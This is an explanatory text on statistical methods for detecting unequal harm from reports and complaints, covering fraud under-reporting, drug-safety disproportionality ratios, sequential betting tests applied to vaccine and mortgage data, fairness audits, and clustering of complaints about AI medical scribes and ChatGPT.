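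The share of victims who complain can vary widely with the kind of harm. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, a survey of fraud victims, found that about 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. Fewer than 1% of people who had bought a fraudulent weight-loss product had complained to either. More educated victims were also more likely to complain.

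In their paper on AIR, Dai and colleagues also mention verifying some of the reports. This helps to estimate how many are false, but it provides no information about people who were harmed and did not report it.

Record linkage uses an independent list of the people a system has harmed. Raval had such lists from company customer databases that the government had obtained, and he used postal codes to compare where victims lived with where complaints came from. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, he estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rises from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. If an area with only Black residents had the same complaint rate as an otherwise similar area with none, it would have about 2.6 times as many victims per resident.

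Lack of information does not seem to explain the gap. The fall for Black residents was at least as steep when victims had lost thousands of dollars, and would almost certainly have noticed, as when they had lost less than about $100. Raval found limited evidence for another explanation, that people who feel alienated from society are less inclined to complain.

Raval then used his estimates to give more weight to complaints from areas that under-report. In the unweighted national data for 2015, the complaint rate was slightly higher in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents. After weighting, the implied rate of victimisation was more than three times as high in the heavily Black areas. The weights come from nine fraud cases and describe areas rather than individuals, so the exact figure may not hold for other kinds of complaint. But the result is consistent with victim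 surveys, which also find that minorities are defrauded much more often than complaints suggest.

### Ratios that need no count of users

Drug safety agencies receive reports about thousands of medicines, often without knowing how many people take each one. They look for unusual patterns using disproportionality ratios, which compare reports only with other reports. In a made-up example, an analyst wants to know whether reports of liver injury are unusually common for drug X.

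| | Reports of liver injury | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the most common measures. The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of drug X's reports that mention liver injury by the share for all other drugs:

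(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 10

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares:

(20 ÷ 180) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 99,000) = 11

One common rule flags a drug and a side effect as a pair if they have at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect by chance.

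If twice as many people took drug X, or if its users became twice as likely to report every kind of problem, both numbers in its row would double and the ratios would stay the same, so the analyst needs neither a count of users nor an estimate of general under-reporting. Both ratios can still be misleading when people report one side effect of one drug more readily, for example after news coverage.

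However, the ratios do not measure risk. If drug X caused every side effect twice as often as other drugs did, and people reported the different effects equally readily, its proportional reporting ratios would all be 1. The ratios also depend on unrelated complaints, an effect pharmacologists call masking. If patients sent another 1,800 reports about nausea from drug X, liver injury would fall from 10% to 1% of its reports and the ratio from 10 to 1, although the danger to the liver had not changed.

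Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the ratios as a first screen, after which clinicians should read the individual reports. They advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs, and cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for cause and effect. A recent study of three prostate cancer drugs, *Interstitial pneumonia signals of apalutamide, darolutamide, and enzalutamide in FAERS and JADER*, interprets its reporting odds ratios more cautiously, as disproportionate reporting, because the databases lack complete figures on how many people took each drug.

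An administrator who does not know the ages of a chatbot's users could apply the same method to the ages given in reports. If payment dates account for 30% of older people's complaints and 10% of everyone else's, the chatbot may be handling older people's questions about payments badly. But the comparison could not show that older people suffer more harm overall, because the administrator would also need to know what share of the chatbot's users are older.

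### When the assumptions fail

Base shares are often estimates. To study heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, Dai, Gradu and colleagues needed the share of vaccinated people in each combination of age and sex, but the government data gave age and sex separately. They multiplied the two shares, which is correct only if vaccinated men and women had the same age distribution. For example, if 12% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and half were men, the estimated base share for young men would be 6%. If young men sent 12% of the reports, they would seem to report at twice the average rate. But if their true base share was 8%, they would be reporting at 1.5 times the average rate, which would not be evidence of extra risk with b = 1.5.

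Reports per user and reports per conversation measure different things. If older residents consult the housing chatbot three times as often as others, the number of reports per user would show their greater exposure to errors, while the number per conversation would show whether the chatbot answers them less accurately.

Coordinated reports can create a pattern or hide one. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 100 of 1,000 reports, exactly its share. If a campaign adds 150 false reports in the group's name, its share of reports rises to 22%, and b = 1.5 now implies a relative risk of at least 1.45. If the group instead sends 200 of the original 1,000 reports and someone adds 1,000 false ones from other groups, its share falls from 20% to 10% and the excess disappears. A company could hide a problem this way without removing or changing any genuine reports.

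The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It attributes the increase partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that act for individuals. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the bureau wrote in its annual report that language models and AI agents were helping people flood the system with "duplicative and spurious" submissions. In June 2026 the bureau said that, without changes, it could not rely on the data to reflect what consumers were experiencing.

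The three national credit reporting agencies nevertheless closed 2.1 million of the complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million the year before. This makes it hard to dismiss the whole increase in complaints as abuse, though it does not prove that all 2.1 million were valid, since companies had been defining this category differently.

Repeated wording doesn't prove abuse either. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, describes a text comparison in which 1.7 million of 3.8 million long complaints were exact duplicates. Some may have come from people with real errors on their credit records who copied a template because they didn't know what to write. An administrator could run the analysis with and without the near-identical reports and treat a finding as doubtful if it depended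 on them.

Measures against false reports can also discourage true ones. In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings that people should dispute a credit record with the reporting agency before complaining to the bureau. *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, calls this an attempt to stifle complaints and says the warnings also appear to people complaining about mortgages or debt collection. If the warnings deter some groups more than others, they will change those groups' report-to-incidence ratios, and an estimate of b from before February may no longer hold.

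A group that never reports has a zero share of the reports, however many of its members are harmed, and its silence raises the shares of the other groups. Suppose a system harms 2% of people in each half of the population, but only one half ever reports. That half sends all the reports, which is twice its base share, although its relative risk is 1. Its members may report only a small fraction of the harm they suffer, but their ratio of reports to harms is still twice the average because the other half reports nothing. The administrator would need to set b to at least 2 to avoid a false conclusion, even though nobody exaggerated or complained unusually often.

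Some people do not report harm because they do not know it happened. In one of Raval's cases, a company bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them about $30 to $40 each for nothing. It charged about two million people and drew 0.7 complaints per 1,000 victims. Some victims may never have looked closely at their bank statements. Likewise, someone denied a loan knows the decision but not how the lender treated similar applicants.

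If a harm is equally hard for every group to notice, the relative risk calculation can still work, because every group's report-to-incidence ratio falls by the same proportion. But some people are better able to check what they are told. A resident with an advice worker may discover that the housing chatbot understated their benefit, while a resident without one may accept the lower amount and never complain. The city could find cases like the second resident's by checking a random sample of conversations, including unreported ones.

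## Testing for unequal harm as reports arrive

The city receives reports throughout the year. If its housing benefit chatbot begins to mislead one group of residents, staff will want to know within weeks, so they may recalculate each group's share of the reports whenever a new one arrives. Ordinary statistical tests are not designed for this, and staff who repeat one after every report will eventually conclude that there is a disparity even if none exists.

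### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level keeps false alarms to 5% only if the analyst fixes the number of observations in advance and checks the result once. Even if a group's true share of the reports is what it should be, its observed share will drift up and down by chance as reports come in. An analyst who checks after every report and stops at the first significant result will often stop when chance has pushed the share unusually high.

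The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an early calculation by McPherson, a statistician, who showed that ten checks on accumulating data raise a 5% false alarm rate to nearly 20%. The rate would be 40% for ten independent tests, but it is lower here because each check reuses the earlier data. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a worst case of 26.1%, when the analyst tests after every observation.

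McPherson found that a stricter level of 1.07% at each of the ten checks would keep the overall rate at 5%. This works for a clinical trial with ten planned checks, but a reporting system has no planned end. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

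A sequential test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the analyst checks the results or when they stop. Statisticians have worked on such tests since the 1940s. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, adapted them for companies' A/B tests, where staff watch the results on a live dashboard. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effects and checked it after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false alarms, while the sequential test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. However, a sequential test requires stronger evidence at any given moment than a single planned test would.

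### The procedure for reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues apply sequential testing to reports about one system. The administrator works through these steps:

1. List the groups to monitor. They may overlap, so the list can include women, people over 70, and women over 70.
2. Find each group's base share.
3. Choose β, the overrepresentation that would justify an alarm, and α, the acceptable chance of ever raising a false one.
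4. Start a running statistic for each group.
5. Update every group's statistic when a report arrives, including the groups to which the reporter does not belong.
6. Flag any group whose statistic reaches its limit.

The null hypothesis for each group is that its true share of the reports is no more than β times its base share. If a group has a base share of 10% and β is 1.5, the null hypothesis is that the group sends at most 15% of the reports. A flag is evidence that the group's share of reports is above that threshold. To turn this into a minimum relative risk, the administrator has to assume a value for b and divide β by b.

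### Counting reports

The simpler version of the test counts the reports from each group and flags the group when the count reaches

limit after t reports = t × β × base share + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(m × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

Here m is the number of groups. The first term is the count expected from a group exactly at the threshold. The second is an allowance for chance, and the (2 + log₂ t)² inside it accounts for repeated checking. Setting C to ½ guarantees the false alarm rate at any number of reports. Setting it to √(q × (1 − q)), where q is β times the base share, lowers the limit, so alarms come sooner, but the guarantee is only approximate and can fail when there are few reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore required a minimum number of reports before this version could raise an alarm.

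For a single group with a base share of 10%, β = 1.5 and α = 5%, the limits are as follows.

| Reports from everyone | Needed from the group, guaranteed version | Needed from the group, approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 215 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 1,710 | 1,650 |

An ordinary test, used once after 100 reports, would need only about 22 from the group. In the guaranteed version, the required share falls from 35% to 17.1% as reports accumulate, and it keeps getting closer to 15%. A group that sends 16% of the reports will eventually exceed the required share, but only after a very long wait.

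### Betting against the null hypothesis

The second version imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group. Let q again be β times the base share. Let x be 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be the gambler's stake, between 0 and 1. Then

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x − q))

With q = 0.15 and a full stake of 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.85 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends 15% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. If it sends less, the average is below 1. The gambler can therefore expect to make money only if the null hypothesis is false.

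Even if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can get rich for a while by luck, but the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This result is called Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose that many gamblers start with one unit each and stop if they reach 20. If more than one in 20 got there, their winnings alone would bring the average above one unit, and in this game the average cannot rise. The administrator can therefore flag the group when the wealth reaches 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how many reports arrive.

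The right stake depends on how overrepresented the group is. If it sends 30% of the reports, a full stake makes the wealth grow by about 7% per report. If it sends 20%, a full stake loses about 0.7% per report in the long run, even though the null hypothesis is false. A stake of 0.39 would gain 0.9% per report and reach 20 units after about 330 reports. Because nobody knows the true share in advance, Dai, Gradu and colleagues adjust the stake after each report with a rule called Online Newton Step:

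z = (x − q) ÷ (1 + λ × (x − q))

next λ = λ + 2.22 × z ÷ (1 + the sum of every z² so far)

The rule replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Six reports, three of them from the group, give the following results.

| Report | From the group? | Stake (λ) | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | No | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
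| 4 | No | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 5 | No | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.63 | 1.53 | 1.62 |

The first stake is zero because there is no earlier report to learn from. Three of the six reports came from a group with a tenth of the users, but the wealth is only 1.62 because so few reports are weak evidence.

The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) also explains e-values using a gambler's winnings, and *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) sets out the theory at length. Researchers can combine e-values from independent sources by multiplying them. If the city's reports gave an e-value of 5 for one group, and a tenants' union that collected reports from other people got 6 for the same hypothesis, the combined value would be 30. That would justify an alarm at the 5% level,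 though neither value would be enough alone.

### Correcting for many groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues limit false alarms across many groups by dividing α by the number of groups, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 29 groups and α = 10%, the gambler's wealth must reach 290 instead of 10 before the administrator flags a group.

The wealth compounds, so the time to an alarm grows much more slowly than the limit. Suppose again that a group sends 30% of the reports, the threshold is 15% and the stake is 1. The wealth takes about 33 reports to reach 10 and about 80 to reach 290, so a limit 29 times as high takes about two and a half times as long to reach. Doubling the list to 58 groups would add only about 10 reports. When Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their tests on real vaccine reports with and without the correction, the difference in speed was fairly small, though it varied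 between the tests.

The correction is stricter than it needs to be when groups overlap. *ATHOS* (2026) describes a clinical trial of AIDS treatment with 221 subgroups, many of which share patients. Under a standard correction, the first subgroup is significant only if its result is at least 3.69 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test. But subgroups that share patients tend to produce false alarms together, so the 221 tests are not independent chances of error. A method that accounted for the overlap could use a lower threshold. Dai, Gradu and colleagues leave this improvement to future work.

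Group size has a larger effect on how quickly a group is flagged. Suppose two groups each send twice their base share of the reports, and β is 1.5. The larger group has a base share of 20%, so it sends 40% of the reports against a threshold of 30%. The smaller has a base share of 2%, so it sends 4% against a threshold of 3%. With the best possible stakes and a limit of 20, the larger group would reach the limit after about 130 reports and the smaller after about 1,900. An administrator who stops monitoring after the first alarm could therefore miss a small group that suffers as much or more.

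### The vaccine trial

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested the method on reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database for suspected side effects of vaccines. Patients may report to it, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. COVID-19 vaccines are now well known to have raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. The researchers took the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, processed them in the order they arrived, and monitored 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, with α set at 10%.

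The table gives the number of myocarditis reports from everyone before each test flagged the group, with the date in 2021.

| Group | β | Betting test | Counting test, guaranteed | Counting test, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 29 | 2 | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 34 (22 February) |
| Men aged 18 to 29 | 3 | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) | 70 (30 March) |
| Boys aged 12 to 17 | 2 | 241 (8 May) | 530 (30 May) | 256 (10 May) |
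| Boys aged 12 to 17 | 3 | 302 (15 May) | 612 (6 June) | 324 (18 May) |

Rerunning the test on the same reports with a higher β does not weaken the guarantee, so an administrator can start with a low β and raise it to learn how large the excess is. The later date for boys partly reflects when they became eligible for vaccination. US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May, so the betting test's flag on 8 May must have come mainly from reports about boys of 16 and 17.

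The order of the reports also affected how quickly the tests flagged a group. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and reran the tests with β = 2. After 100 reports, the approximate counting test had flagged at least one group in all 100 shuffles, the betting test in about 80 and the guaranteed counting test in about 20.

These dates make the method look more useful than it might have been at the time, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have drawn attention to it. But an alarm on 23 March would have required someone to be monitoring myocarditis by then. An administrator could have monitored 1,000 side effects from the start, with 29 groups for each. The wealth limit would then have been 290,000 instead of 290, which takes about 2.2 times as long to reach at a steady rate of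 growth. That delay might have been acceptable, but the trial did not test it.

The method could have added a breakdown by age and sex. According to Dai and colleagues, doctors first noticed myocarditis as a problem among vaccinated people in general, and researchers found that it was concentrated in younger men only when they later analysed the VAERS reports.

Another weakness is that the base shares for each combination of age and sex are estimates. But a flag at β = 3 would still show at least double representation unless the group's true base share were more than one and a half times the estimate.

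A more basic limit is that a flag does not establish that the vaccine caused myocarditis. Dai, Gradu and colleagues chose β = 2 by assuming that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, a flag shows only that some of the group's reports are genuine. Young men are also more prone to myocarditis even without vaccination, so they could be overrepresented even if the vaccine had no effect. For this reason, safety monitors usually compare reports with the historical rate of an illness. The trial shows that the method can find an overrepresented group quickly, but doctors would still have needed a comparison with unvaccinated young men to establish that the vaccine was the cause.

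### The mortgage simulation

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran the second trial on their simulated mortgage complaints. They defined harm as being denied a loan despite having a healthy level of debt. The simulation covered 115 groups of applicants for conventional loans from three of the largest lenders.

In the most favourable of the three reporting patterns, the share of denied applicants who reported fell in steps from 90% of those with healthy debts to 10% of those with the worst debts. In the second, every denied applicant reported. The third reversed the first, so only 10% of those with healthy debts (the people who had suffered the harm) reported, against 90% of those with the worst debts. The researchers ran each test on 100 random orders of the reports, again with α at 10%. The table shows the average number of reports before the first flag and, in brackets, the average true relative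 risk of the group flagged.

| β | Who reports | Betting test | Counting test, guaranteed | Counting test, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Mostly healthy debts | 638 (1.70) | 2,002 (1.67) | 85 (1.62) |
| 1.2 | Every denied applicant | 519 (1.65) | 1,546 (1.60) | 69 (1.59) |
| 1.2 | Mostly unhealthy debts | 403 (1.65) | 1,065 (1.53) | 60 (1.50) |
| 1.6 | Mostly healthy debts | 4,157 (1.82) | 11,755 (1.73) | 886 (1.68) |
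| 1.6 | Every denied applicant | 2,714 (1.75) | 7,410 (1.72) | 586 (1.69) |
| 1.6 | Mostly unhealthy debts | 1,688 (1.71) | 4,668 (1.72) | 271 (1.05) |

In most rows, the tests flagged groups that the lenders really had denied more often despite healthy debts. The exception is the approximate counting test in the last row, which raised an alarm after only 271 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above that of applicants as a whole. Under the same conditions, the betting test raised an alarm after 1,688 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71.

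The approximate test's statistical guarantee may still have held, because it covers only a group's share of the reports, not its rate of harm. A relative risk of 1.05 with β = 1.6 requires the group's report-to-incidence ratio to be at least 1.52 times the average, which is plausible in this pattern. The alarm also came soonest in this pattern in every column, so an administrator should not treat a fast alarm as a sign of serious harm.

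Small increases in β can make the wait much longer. At β = 1.8, with reports mostly from people with healthy debts, the betting test needed 16,425 reports on average, and in one of the 100 runs it raised no alarm even after 40,000 reports. The guaranteed counting test raised no alarm in any run. If a nonprofit receives 20 reports a week about a lender, and every denied applicant is equally willing to report, the betting test would take about six months to flag a group at β = 1.2 and more than two and a half years at β = 1.6. By then, the lender might have replaced its software. A nonprofit would do better to start with a low β, investigate any group the test flags, and keep the test running at higher values.

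### When the auditor sees every decision

An auditor with access to a system's decisions can avoid the uncertainty about who reports. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same kind of gambler to compare two groups directly. The auditor takes one decision from each group at a time and calculates

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for group 1 − decision for group 2))

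For a lender, a denial could be coded as 1 and an approval as 0. If both applicants get the same result, the gambler's wealth does not change. With a stake of 0.2, it rises by 20% when the lender denies only the applicant from group 1 and falls by 20% when it denies only the applicant from group 2. The stake can also be negative, so the gambler can bet that either group is denied more often. If the lender denies both groups at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average. The auditor again raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

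Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with an ordinary test that an auditor repeats after each new batch of decisions, using data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Without a correction, the repeated test wrongly flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time in some runs. Halving the significance level for each new batch fixed this, but the test then usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. In a further experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its limit on false alarms, while even the corrected ordinary test sometimes exceeded its own.

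As in an audit with a fixed sample, halving the gap between the groups roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. An auditor can build a small permitted gap into the bets, but the test will then be slow whenever the true gap is only just over the limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, met this problem in audits that could find either compliance or violation. When a model's gap was close to the limit, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching either finding. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes reduced the number of queries, but helped little in these cases.

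Complete decision records are better evidence than reports when they show the harm, as they do for loan denials, because the auditor does not have to guess b. But a log of the city's chatbot would not show which answers were wrong, so staff would have to check each one. Outsiders may also need the operator's permission to see the records, but they can collect reports without it.

### Problems that remain

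The analysis by Dai, Gradu and colleagues assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same population. They note that this assumption can be relaxed. The betting test's guarantee holds as long as the chance that the next report comes from the group, given all earlier reports, never exceeds β times the group's base share. Reports that prompt other reports can easily break this condition. Suppose an advice centre helps five older residents complain about the same wrong answer on one afternoon. With a threshold of 15% and a full stake, five reports in a row from one group multiply the wealth by almost 22, enough for an alarm at the 5% level if the city monitors only that group. All five reports may be true, but they are not independent evidence that older people are at higher risk. Staff could merge reports with a common origin if they can recognise them.

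An update to the system creates the opposite problem, because a long period without trouble beforehand can delay an alarm. With a base share of 10% and a threshold of 15%, the guaranteed counting test from earlier would flag a group after about 170 reports if an update raised the group's share of reports to 30% at the start. If the group had sent its normal 10% of the first 1,000 reports before the update, the test would need about 940 further reports to flag it, because the earlier ones would keep the group's overall share low.

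The city could restart the test after every update, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm, so the city would have to divide α among the restarts. The city also may not know when the developer changes the model. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of the betting test that divides the initial wealth among many possible starting dates. A gambler with a hundredth of a unit on the right date must grow it by an extra factor of 100 to reach the limit. At 7% growth per report, this takes about 65 extra reports, far fewer than the delay in the counting example. None of these tests is certain to detect a disparity that disappears before enough evidence accumulates.

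Base shares can change too. If more older residents start to use the chatbot, they will send more reports even if its answers are as good as before. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say that the tests can easily account for changing base shares, but the administrator has to know what they are.

Finally, the administrator must list the groups before looking at the reports. The list can include more than age, sex and race. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest including the batch of a medicine, to detect a manufacturing fault, and the city could include the language that residents use. But if staff read the first 200 reports, notice that many come from people with irregular incomes, and then test that group on the same 200 reports, the guarantee no longer applies, because the reports that prompted the hypothesis will seem to support it.

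Zhou and colleagues show that an auditor who can choose which cases to examine can search for weak spots without listing them in advance. They tested software that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its answers agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An automated auditor chose each case based on earlier results and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The bets remained valid because the auditor placed each one before seeing the result. In some experiments, audits of this kind reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

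People decide when to send reports to the city and what to write about, so staff cannot direct the search in the same way. Staff could set aside part of α for hypotheses that come up later and test each one only on reports that arrive after they have written it down. To test a hypothesis about residents with irregular incomes, they would also need to find out how many of the chatbot's users belong to that group, which the city may never have recorded.

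## Finding problems nobody listed in advance

A sequential test can only monitor groups and harms that someone has listed. If residents complain that a city's housing benefit chatbot gives out a phone number that no longer works, the test won't raise an alarm unless staff have already made wrong phone numbers a category. To find a problem like this, someone has to read the complaints. One person can read 50 in an afternoon, but for 50,000 the city would need software to sort them first.

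### From free text to a list of problems

Software and staff can turn a pile of complaints into a list of problems in five steps:

1. A language model converts each complaint into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Complaints with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
2. A program uses the embeddings to put similar complaints into clusters. Alternatively, it extracts features, which are ideas that recur across the complaints, and scores each complaint on every feature.
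3. A person or a language model reads examples from each cluster or feature and writes a label.
4. The program counts the complaints under each label.
5. Staff read some of the complaints to check that the labels fit.

Nobody has to name the problems in advance, but people still make choices that affect which problems are found. One standard method, k-means, puts every complaint into exactly one of a fixed number of clusters. With five clusters, complaints about the dead phone number might be lost in a general group about contacting the council. With 50, they might be split among three groups, each too small to attract attention. Other methods form a cluster only where many complaints are close together and leave the rest unsorted. The clusters are tidier, but the first three complaints about a new problem will probably be left unsorted.

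Labels also affect how staff respond to complaints. The same 40 complaints could be labelled "outdated contact details" or "chatbot invents phone numbers". Staff would correct the council's website if they saw the first label, but go to the chatbot's supplier if they saw the second.

### Comments on a hospital's AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors' comments on a scribe made by Abridge and used in a large US hospital system. The app let doctors comment on the note from each appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it for 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments, one for every 107 appointments. Only 55 of the physicians wrote any, and one of them wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

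The researchers clustered the comments twice. The first round left 148 comments unsorted, although many were clearly about safety. The researchers then read the clusters and removed four, containing 77 comments, that seemed unrelated to safety. Some of the removed comments were fragments such as "Also", and one cluster consisted entirely of praise for the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". The second round sorted the remaining 390 comments into eight clusters.

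| Cluster | Comments | Share | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing risks and benefits of surgery |
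| Attribution | 37 | 9.5% | Confusion over who said what or who was present |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% | Text in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised information |
| History and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, issues that nobody had discussed |

The first round probably discarded something useful. One of the four clusters it removed was mostly praise but included a few comments about errors when an interpreter was present. When the researchers asked a language model to summarise all 467 comments, interpreter problems were among its ten themes, but they were missing from its summary of the comments left after filtering. A few comments are weak evidence, but a hospital would want to know about errors of this kind because they would mainly affect patients who do not speak English.

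The size of the second-largest cluster is also misleading. Dai, Huang and colleagues believe it mostly reflects one sleep specialist who commented often, so it is not evidence that the scribe does especially badly in sleep medicine. They tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments per physician, which affected five people, and clustering again. A sleep cluster of 13 comments still appeared. Given the ten-comment limit, at least two physicians must have written them, which suggests the problem was not entirely one person's. But for each of the five, the correction kept the ten comments closest to that person's average and discarded the most unusual ones, which may be the most likely to reveal something new. Reporting the number of physicians in each cluster beside the number of comments would have shown the imbalance without discarding anything.

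The 72 medication comments amount to one for every 700 appointments, but this figure does not measure how often errors occur. A separate survey of scribe users drew 428 responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' products. Some described invented diagnoses and examination findings, while others said the notes were accurate and needed little editing. The survey makes it less likely that the safety concerns came only from a few habitual complainers, but it does not measure the error rate either.

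### A census of three other scribes

The 415 physicians who wrote nothing may have had few errors to report, or they may have fixed the errors themselves or missed them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) gives some idea of how many errors could go unreported. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, encounters from a US research collection and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

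An AI model then searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers tried to refute each of those, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. A physician on the team checked 21 of these findings without knowing which had survived and upheld 20. An independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

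If the hospital's notes had failed as often as those in the census, about 15,700 of them would have contained an error, or 40 for every comment about safety. Even at a failure rate of 5%, about 2,500 notes would have been flawed, compared with 390 comments. But the hospital's true rate can't be inferred from the census. The scribes in the census had no access to patient records. Such access might have prevented some of the invented names and sexes that made up the second-largest group of failures. The consultations were also not a sample of any hospital's work, and the census did not measure what a doctor would have corrected before signing the note.

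The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards. When reviewers had to refute every error they defensibly could, 27.8% of the notes contained a failure. When the same model looked for anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure was 96.5%. The two clinicians seem to have been closer to the second standard, since they judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Physicians also apply a standard when they decide whether a mistake is worth a comment, and nobody knows how strict it is.

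Medication problems were prominent in both studies, which is a reason to check them first. But each method found problems that the other would probably have missed. The physicians complained about a missing phone number for the sleep centre, which matters a lot in one clinic but which few testers would think to check for. The census found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A busy doctor might miss an invented examination because it looks normal.

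Fox and colleagues also clustered their findings, and their results show that such lists can be unstable. Their program produced 17 clusters, then 20 and 21 when rerun from different random starting points, and as many as 54 with other settings. One cluster did not fit any category in their scheme. A clinician had proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the notes recorded the splint as applied. All 11 findings in the cluster came from this consultation, because several searches had found the same mistake in notes from two products. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represented about two distinct errors. As with the sleep specialist's comments, the cluster identified a real kind of problem, but its size was a poor guide to how common the problem was.

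### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Public posts can reveal problems in a product whose maker does not share its records. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned 128 recurring features and approximated each post's embedding from four of them. A language model named the features and marked which posts had each one. The researchers dropped 42 features that were generic, rare or outside their interests, such as those about images, leaving 86. Two simpler methods found largely similar features, including one for therapy, so the main findings do not depend on the autoencoder.

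To find out when a topic started to grow, the researchers fitted a line that could change slope when OpenAI released a major model:

share of posts on day t = starting level + sum of (change in slope at each past release × days since that release)

Most of the features reflect ChatGPT becoming ordinary. The share of posts about programming fell from 5.0% in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and the share about education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. These declines don't show that people stopped using ChatGPT for code or homework, because people tend to post about what is new or upsetting, and some discussions may have moved to specialist forums.

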